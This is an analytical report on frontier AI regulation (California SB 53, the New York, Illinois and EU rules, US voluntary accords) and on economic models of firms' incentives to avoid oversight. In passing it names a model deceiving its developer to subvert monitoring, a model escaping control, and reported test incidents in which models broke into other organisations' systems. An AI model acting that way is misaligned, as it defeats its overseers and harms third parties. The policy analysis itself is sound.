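# How AI firms' incentives to avoid oversight shape the governance of frontier models

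## Who oversees frontier AI developers now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. Few laws deal specifically with these companies, and those laws are recent. California has imposed safety duties on them since January 2026, and the European Union has had the power to fine them since August 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that start to apply in 2027. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI.

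Oversight takes up a developer's time and money, can delay a release, and can reveal things the company would prefer to keep private. A developer can therefore benefit from less oversight, and lawmakers who overlook this incentive may write rules that don't work as intended.

### Scrutiny, avoidance and evasion

Regulatory scrutiny is the chance that an authority, or someone reporting to it, learns what a firm does and can act on it. Both halves matter. An agency that receives detailed reports but has no power to respond exercises little scrutiny, and so does an agency that can impose large fines but has no means of finding a breach. Information about a firm can reach an authority in several ways:

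- A law can require disclosure, so that the firm publishes documents about its models or files them with an agency.
- A law can require incident reports, which the firm sends when something has gone wrong.
- Inspectors can look for themselves, by demanding records, entering premises or testing a model.
- Auditors from outside the firm can check its conduct against its obligations. Often the firm chooses and pays them.
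- Whistleblowers, usually employees, can tell an authority what the firm has left out.
- Courts can order a firm to hand over internal documents during a lawsuit.
- Investors ask about risks to their money, and securities law punishes companies that mislead them.
- Journalists publish what they find, and regulators read it.

Firms write their own disclosures and incident reports, which is a weakness of both. Inspection depends least on the firm's account, but it requires staff who understand the models well enough to test them.

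Developers can escape a rule's burden through avoidance, which is lawful but sometimes defeats the rule's purpose, or through evasion, which is unlawful and hides a breach. If a law imposed duties on training runs above a certain size, a developer that kept a run just below that threshold would be avoiding the duties, while one that crossed it and reported a false figure would be evading them. The distinction matters for remedies because monitoring can detect evasion, but only a change in the rule can stop avoidance.

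### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its coverage depends on two tests. The first is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step by a computer. Developers must count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning.

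Under the other test, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and is subject to most of the duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards the developer would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The state sets no maximum level of risk for a model, and the developer decides what the framework promises. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

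All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as the risk that a developer's activity will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

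The remaining duties fall at different moments in the life of a model:

- When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, calls for a separate filing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company itself specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The public has no right to see these summaries.
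- After discovering a "critical safety incident", a developer has 15 days to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring or controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

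California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a missing document, an unreported incident, a materially false statement about risk, and a failure to follow the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general or a federal authority. They can sue if the company retaliates. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

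*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the claims. The provisions for checking are the weaker part of the law. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the internal-use summaries, but SB 53 itself gives no agency a right to test a model or enter a company's premises. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step and write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

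### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought what had been a quite different law close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. All three states use the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations of compute and $500 million in revenue. Only a handful of models currently pass the compute threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, although analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

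The main differences, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the law firm Wilson Sonsini set out, are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
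| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes two other distinctive features of New York's law: it exempts universities engaged in research, and it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The territorial limit may help the law withstand a court challenge, because the US Constitution restricts how far a state can burden trade beyond its borders.

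The largest addition in Illinois is an annual audit. Each large frontier developer must retain an independent third party to examine whether it has complied with the framework requirements. The auditor has a right to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must identify material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit requirements do not apply before 2028, but lawyers disagree about when some other provisions take effect. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in January 2027, while the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says incident reporting and whistleblower protections also start in 2028.

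Connecticut has passed a narrower law with the same thresholds. It covers whistleblowers and internal reporting, and its ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026.

John Bailey compared the California, New York and Illinois statutes in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of frontier AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law.

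### The EU AI Act

The European Union sets its compute threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, as Third Way notes.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, lists providers' duties under the EU AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report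 serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these extra duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market by then, so two models from the same company can have different obligations.

In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the law. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it some other way. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed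 only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

The Commission could not punish violations of these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

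### The AI Office's staff and first requests

On paper, then, the EU has the stronger inspection powers, but it has few people to use them. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the responsible unit had 36 staff. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 people in the whole AI Office, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the office by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the powers, argues that such a small office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement, a period ending by early February 2027, to set the tone for years.

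The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Businesses that build on another company's model have a legal right to complain about that company. In September 2026 the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what providers told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

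The AI Office first used its new powers within the month, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, dates the first requests to 29 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August, which is probably right. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv about the requests in the week they went out (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), whereas 29 August falls on the weekend when she wrote about them on LinkedIn.

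More than 30 companies received requests for information, the Commission confirmed on 1 September (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It asked a larger group of companies, which had not published summaries of their training data, about those summaries and about copyright. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine as large as the one for breaking the substantive rules. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

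By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 stressed that a request is not in itself a finding that a company has broken the law. That month Virkkunen named two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to them because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, and the AI Office has yet to test how far its authority extends.

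### What US federal law requires

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, report a safety incident or submit a model for testing before release. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on 2 December 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. Several bills would introduce such duties, but none has become law, as Tam noted in *United States* in late November.

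The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may choose to give the government access for 30 days before a wider release. The administration shortened this window from 90 days in an earlier draft in response to industry concerns, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may have little idea beforehand whether its model will qualify.

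At the end of September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with the president at the White House. They committed to maintaining internal controls, accepting outside audits and giving their boards a role in oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments resemble some of the duties in the Illinois law, but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a signatory could drop its audits without breaking any law.

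The administration has also issued an executive order against state AI laws, but the order had not displaced the state frontier rules by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). SB 53 would give way to a conflicting federal statute, but Congress has not passed one.

General federal law still applies to AI companies, and the government has used it forcefully at least once. In June 2026, the government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic said it could not verify nationality in real time, and on 12 June it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later, more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Four days after that, the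 government lifted the restrictions, except for some on Mythos 5 that still applied to organisations outside the United States. Federal officials could therefore interrupt the distribution of a frontier model immediately, even though the law did not require its developer to tell them about the model's risks before release.

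## When avoiding oversight pays

The economic theory of lawbreaking goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the best alternative use of their time and resources. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He also allowed for differences in people's willingness to break the law. The simplest version of the theory leaves that out and considers a firm moved only by cost.

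### The deterrence condition

Suppose that following a rule costs a firm k. If the firm ignores the rule, it saves k, but an authority may find the breach and act on it. The chance of this is the detection probability, p. The firm would then pay a fine F and suffer other losses L, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Breaking the rule therefore costs p(F + L) on average, and the firm complies if

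k < p(F + L).

F and L stand for what the firm expects to lose, which may be far less than the legal maximum.

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and would lose $200 million if it delayed a release to comply. A single fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, would not deter this developer even if detection were certain, because it would still save $199 million by not complying. A court would have to find more than 200 separate violations before the fines outweighed the saving. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million, which would deter the developer if the probability of detection, p, exceeded one third.

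Other losses change the result considerably. The table gives the detection probability above which the developer complies:

| Other losses (L) | With a $1 million fine | With a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never complies | 33% |
| $400 million | 50% | 20% |
| $1.4 billion | 14% | 10% |
| $3.4 billion | 6% | 5% |

The size of the fine hardly matters if discovery would cost the developer billions in lost business, but if customers and courts would not react, the fine is the only deterrent.

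Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same condition to India's data protection law. In their example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees and the damage to the firm's reputation would cost another 1 billion. A 3% chance of detection is then enough to make the firm comply, and they conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the fine. That conclusion depends on the fine being 25 times the cost of compliance. For the AI developer above, the fine is three times its cost of compliance at the European rate but one two-hundredth of it in California, where better detection alone would achieve little.

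The condition also leaves out lawful avoidance. Suppose the developer could spend $100 million on redesigning its training run so that the rule no longer applied. With a fine of $600 million and a detection probability of one half, a breach would cost $300 million on average, compliance $200 million and avoidance $100 million. The developer would choose avoidance, and neither a higher fine nor more inspections would change that choice, because it would not be breaking the rule. A heavier fine can even increase avoidance, since the same developer would break the rule if the fine were only $1 million.

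### Heavy fines and rare inspections

A firm that is indifferent to risk cares only about the average penalty. It responds the same way to a one-in-three chance of a $600 million fine and a one-in-thirty chance of a $6 billion fine, since both cost $200 million on average. Inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the firm to the state. As Becker showed, the cheapest way to deter such offenders would therefore be to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily.

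The law limits how far this policy can go. A $6 billion fine would be 30% of the developer's turnover, ten times the AI Act's ceiling for such a company. When the law caps fines, they can't be raised enough to make up for a low probability of detection.

In Becker's analysis, the effect of punishment also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. An offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity, while one who dislikes risk responds more to severity. Judges commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and the early studies of seven serious US crimes that Becker cites support this belief. Those studies covered individuals who committed crimes such as robbery and burglary, so they are a poor guide to how an AI company's board would respond.

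### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but an agency can choose how often it inspects and may inspect less when firms behave well. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that many analysts had overlooked this kind of response. Police officers may stop patrolling a road where nobody speeds, but the chance of rain doesn't change when people stay at home. Treating an opponent who reacts as though it were part of nature is a mistake that Tsebelis called the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

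A simple game shows why the mistake matters. A firm chooses whether to comply, and at the same time an agency chooses whether to inspect. An inspection costs the agency c and always reveals any breach. Catching a breach is worth B to the agency, and B is larger than c. The fine is larger than the cost of compliance, and for simplicity the firm's other losses, L, are zero.

| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
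|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm: −k; agency: −c | Firm: −k; agency: 0 |
| Firm breaks the rule | Firm: −F; agency: B − c | Firm: 0; agency: 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the firm always complies, inspections are wasteful and the agency stops them. The firm can then save k by breaking the rule, which makes inspections worthwhile again, and once they resume the firm goes back to complying. The game is stable only when both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behavior.

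Those rates follow from two equations. Let r be the rate at which the firm breaks the rule. An inspection brings the agency rB on average and costs c. If rB were larger than c, the agency would always inspect, and if it were smaller, the agency never would. The agency is indifferent only when rB = c, so the breach rate is

r = c/B.

Let q be the rate at which the agency inspects. A breach costs the firm qF on average and compliance costs k. The firm is indifferent when qF = k, so the inspection rate is

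q = k/F.

Suppose an inspection costs the agency $1 million and catching a breach is worth $10 million to it. The developer from the earlier example, which would pay $200 million to comply and faces a possible fine of $600 million, then breaks the rule 10% of the time, and the agency inspects 33% of the time. If lawmakers double the fine to $1.2 billion, the agency inspects 17% of the time, but the developer still breaks the rule 10% of the time.

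The formula for breaches leaves out the fine because the fine does not affect whether an inspection is worth the agency's effort. At first, a higher fine leads more firms to comply. The agency then finds fewer breaches and inspects less, and firms return to their old breach rate. Tsebelis applied this reasoning to regulated industries and concluded that higher fines would not change firms' behaviour in equilibrium. To reduce breaches, lawmakers would have to change the agency's payoffs by making inspections cheaper or successful ones more rewarding. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection would halve the breach rate to 5%.

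The result applies only when the fine exceeds the cost of compliance. A developer that faces a $1 million fine and a $200 million compliance cost breaks the rule even if it is sure to be inspected. Raising the fine above $200 million would reduce its breach rate from 100% to 10%, and further increases would leave it there.

### Objections to the result

Tsebelis offered only indirect evidence, a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is not good evidence that penalties have no effect on crime.

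Other theorists criticized the structure of the game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly, and the exchange also covered whether two players are enough. Repetition seems realistic for frontier AI because there are few developers and an agency will deal with the same ones year after year. A developer caught once may therefore face closer attention for a long time.

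Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the result fails if the policymaker moves first. They also found that even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the available choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small. A developer's choices are rarely discrete, since it can test a model more or less thoroughly.

The disagreement is largely about whether an agency can commit to an inspection rate. If it could credibly promise to inspect 40% of the time, a breach would cost the developer $240 million on average, and the developer would always comply. But the agency would then be paying for inspections that found nothing and would be tempted to cut them. Tsebelis's result depends on the agency giving in. A statute can prevent this by fixing the rate, as Illinois has done by requiring an audit every year from 2028 whatever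 a developer's record. Once the rate is fixed, a larger fine can deter breaches again. An agency with enough staff to inspect only 20% of the time could deter the developer with any fine above $1 billion.

Tsebelis's analysis implies rewarding inspectors for catching breaches, but this has its own risk. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* identifies conditions under which a change in police incentives raises the share of crimes solved but also increases crime and false accusations. An AI regulator whose budget depended on the number of violations it found might similarly pursue trivial, easily proven paperwork errors and neglect dangerous conduct that takes months to investigate.

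### Races, uninsurable harms and missing knowledge

Competition between frontier developers raises k. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer may lose many of its customers through even a short delay. If the delay in the earlier example cost $700 million instead of $200 million, the $600 million fine would no longer deter the developer, even if detection were certain. A delay that applies to every developer costs each of them less, because it shifts far less business from one to another.

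Some possible harms are larger than any developer could pay for. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might be able to spend $200 million on a precaution that eliminates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The precaution prevents an average loss of $1 billion, so society should want it. But the developer can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own average loss is only $100 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Larger damages awards would not help, because the developer couldn't pay them.

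A penalty has to be much larger if it applies only after an accident. Darapaneni and colleagues define the probability of a penalty as the chance that a data breach happens multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects and punishes it. If an authority likewise acted only after an accident, p could be no higher than one in a thousand in this example, and the combined penalty would have to exceed $200 billion, twice what the developer is worth. A fine for omitting the precaution does not depend on an accident, and the authority can collect it while the firm is still solvent.

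Regulators also know much less than developers about the models they oversee. If an inspection in the inspection game reveals a breach only with probability d, the breach rate becomes c/(dB) and the inspection rate k/(dF). If inspectors miss half of all breaches, the developer in the example breaks the rule 20% of the time instead of 10%, and the agency has to inspect 67% of the time instead of 33%. Greater expertise therefore reduces breaches in this game, but a higher fine does not.

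Repeating a weak audit can partly make up for its weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who examines 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those it examines. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding any particular fault in one year and a 69% chance over three. Expecting one such audit would not quite deter the developer facing a $600 million fine, but expecting three would, if its breach could still be discovered throughout that time. The calculation assumes that the auditor knows what a fault looks like, but for a new AI capability, the developer may be the only one who does.

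A developer can also affect what evidence of danger exists. When finding a danger triggers a burdensome duty, the developer has an incentive to test less carefully, and a regulator that relies on the developer's own tests may never learn what a better test would have shown. This incentive follows from such rules and is not evidence that any particular developer has acted on it.

### Customers who pay for safety

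Compliance can also bring in revenue. A bank or hospital may pay more for access to a model if there is evidence that the model is secure and reliable. If compliance costs k and brings in revenue v, its net cost is k − v, and when v is larger than k the firm would do what the rule requires without any law.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how demand for safer AI affects a developer. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing directly.

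The game has four steps. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, negotiates a fee with each firm, and then each firm decides how much safety work to add. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Safety investment takes the form of extra training data, and each firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/N^β,

where N is the total amount of useful safety data, a is the part of the cost that such data can't remove, b measures the cost of accidents, and β describes how quickly more data reduces them. Each firm adds to the provider's contribution until N reaches

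(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of data and A is the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs. If the provider has already supplied more than this, the firm adds nothing.

Tsoy found that competition generally leads the travel agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. But the provider may invest too little, because it pays for all of its own safety work while the negotiated fees give it only part of the benefit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately. More competition does not always help, because it also reduces the agencies' profits and therefore the return on safety.

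The result depends on accidents harming the provider's customers. Tsoy considers lower-impact errors that more data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to pay for protection against a cyberattack that someone else carries out with the same AI model, because the victims are not its customers. Tsoy's main theoretical model also has only one provider, so it doesn't cover what happens when several race to release.

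### Reputation and liability

A good reputation gives a developer something to lose, which raises L and makes compliance more attractive. It can also make honesty more expensive. Suppose that an incident has already happened and that customers will leave once they hear of it. Reporting the incident costs the developer L for certain, while hiding it costs p(F + L) on average. The developer reports only if

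p > L/(F + L).

With a $600 million fine and $400 million in lost business, a developer reports an accident if the probability of detection exceeds 40%. If the lost business is worth $1.4 billion, that probability must exceed 70%. Concern for its reputation can therefore discourage a developer from reporting accidents, even though it also encourages the developer to prevent them. A law can weaken this effect by keeping some reports confidential, but the public then learns less.

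Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, works much like a fine but needs no regulator to start a case. It can also reach a developer indirectly. In Tsoy's model, higher penalties for accidents increase total investment in safety but reduce profits. Tsoy found similar results in an extension that makes the provider itself liable. Liability is less effective for harms that are hard to trace to a particular model or that exceed what the developer can pay.

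### Rules that also bind rivals

A developer may want a rule because it binds its competitors too. Consider two developers that must each decide whether to test a model thoroughly before release. Testing costs $50 million. A developer that tests while its rival doesn't also loses $150 million of business to the faster rival. Each developer's tests bring both of them $40 million, because fewer accidents make customers more willing to use AI at all. The table shows one developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars, relative to a situation in which neither tests:

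| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | +30 | −160 |
| Developer does not test | +190 | 0 |

Each developer is $160 million better off if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them, although each would gain $30 million if both tested. An expected penalty of more than $160 million for skipping would make testing the better choice, and both developers would have reason to support it. Each would still gain by breaking the rule if it could do so unnoticed, so a company's support for regulation does not show that it will comply.

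In this example, both developers would prefer no rule if each one's tests brought each of them less than $25 million in benefits. The rule must also cover every important rival, since a developer it doesn't cover could take business from those that comply.

Large firms may also want regulation out of self-interest, because they can benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford. A $50 million compliance programme takes 0.25% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% of the revenue of one with $500 million. The revenue thresholds in the state laws limit this advantage by exempting smaller developers from most of the duties.

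### When weak rules reduce safety

Commitment can also help firms at different stages of production. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. The generalist brings the model to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. The two firms share revenue, which is proportional to final safety. Costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last. With the simplest parameters, the generalist pays β₀² and the specialist pays (β₁ − β₀)².

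A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either firm or for both. Penalties are so strict that a firm always meets its floor or leaves the market. If the firms split revenue equally, the equations give these results:

| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
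| Floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. If the generalist did no safety work, the final product's safety would be only 0.25 and revenue would fall by half. With a safety floor of 0.49, the generalist can invest nothing in safety and avoid that loss, because the specialist must do all the work to stay in the market. Final safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses almost all of its profit.

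The floor of 0.49 comes from Laufer and colleagues. In their version, the firms also renegotiate the split once they know the rule, which leaves the generalist with about 88% of the revenue and the specialist with no profit. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter, more than in their example. A floor below that range changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both firms a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety.

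Floors for both firms have the opposite effect. In the table, they double safety and raise both payoffs by a third. The firms could not achieve this with a promise alone. If the generalist voluntarily invested 0.5, the specialist would maximise its profit by stopping at 0.75, leaving the generalist with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The rule makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. They also prove that slightly higher floors for both firms always leave both better off in the basic model. When they added performance as a second goal and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, they again found some rules that backfired and others that benefited everyone.

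The benefit to both firms depends on the assumption that safer products earn more revenue. If customers did not pay for safety, a higher floor would only add costs. The model also excludes evasion, because its penalties always work. It has no rival generalist that could win business by releasing sooner.

Tsoy found no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The main difference is how the specialist responds. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety unless a rule forces it to do more, so a weak rule gives the generalist a new chance to shift work onto the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the downstream firms already top up safety to a fixed total. A required minimum below that total changes nothing, and a higher one increases investment unless it is so strict that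 firms stop using the model or the provider leaves the market.

Both models assume that a downstream firm can make up for what the developer leaves undone. That is reasonable when a travel agency trains its chatbot not to give legal advice, but much less so when someone steals the developer's model weights or uses another company's service to get a model's help building a weapon. The travel agency can't prevent either, so a safety rule that applied only to businesses like it would leave those risks to a developer with no new duty to reduce them.

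## How firms in other industries behave when scrutiny rises or falls

If the deterrence condition is right, firms should comply more when a breach is more likely to be discovered. This is hard to test because regulators rarely choose at random which firms to watch. Inspectors tend to visit factories after accidents and banks after losses, so a simple comparison could suggest that inspections cause accidents. The most useful evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to a firm's conduct, such as a calendar or a lottery, determined when an authority was watching.

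### Air monitors on a public calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particle pollution, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. To save money, agencies ran many monitors only one day in six, which cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA published the monitoring dates on its website before each year began.

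Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on and days when they were off. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and recorded how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Because the monitors ran every sixth day, monitored days fell equally often on each day of the week. There is also no reason to expect the weather to follow a six-day cycle, so the incentive to look clean was plausibly the only thing that changed every sixth day.

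Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where an agency retired a monitor that ran one day in six.

The gap in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. A bad reading mattered more near the limit because a county that fails the standard must impose stricter controls on its factories and can lose federal highway money. Zou also found that polluters were cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days, so monitoring did reduce pollution, but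 mostly on the monitored days.

Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, local governments were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask residents to drive less and avoid other polluting activities. Issuing a warning is lawful, and a factory can vary its emissions within the terms of its permit, so much of this behaviour would count as avoidance rather than evasion. The satellite data can't identify which factories responded, but counties with many wood-product manufacturers tended to have large gaps. Zou notes that these plants often run below full capacity, so they can reschedule production more easily.

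### Monitors that go offline

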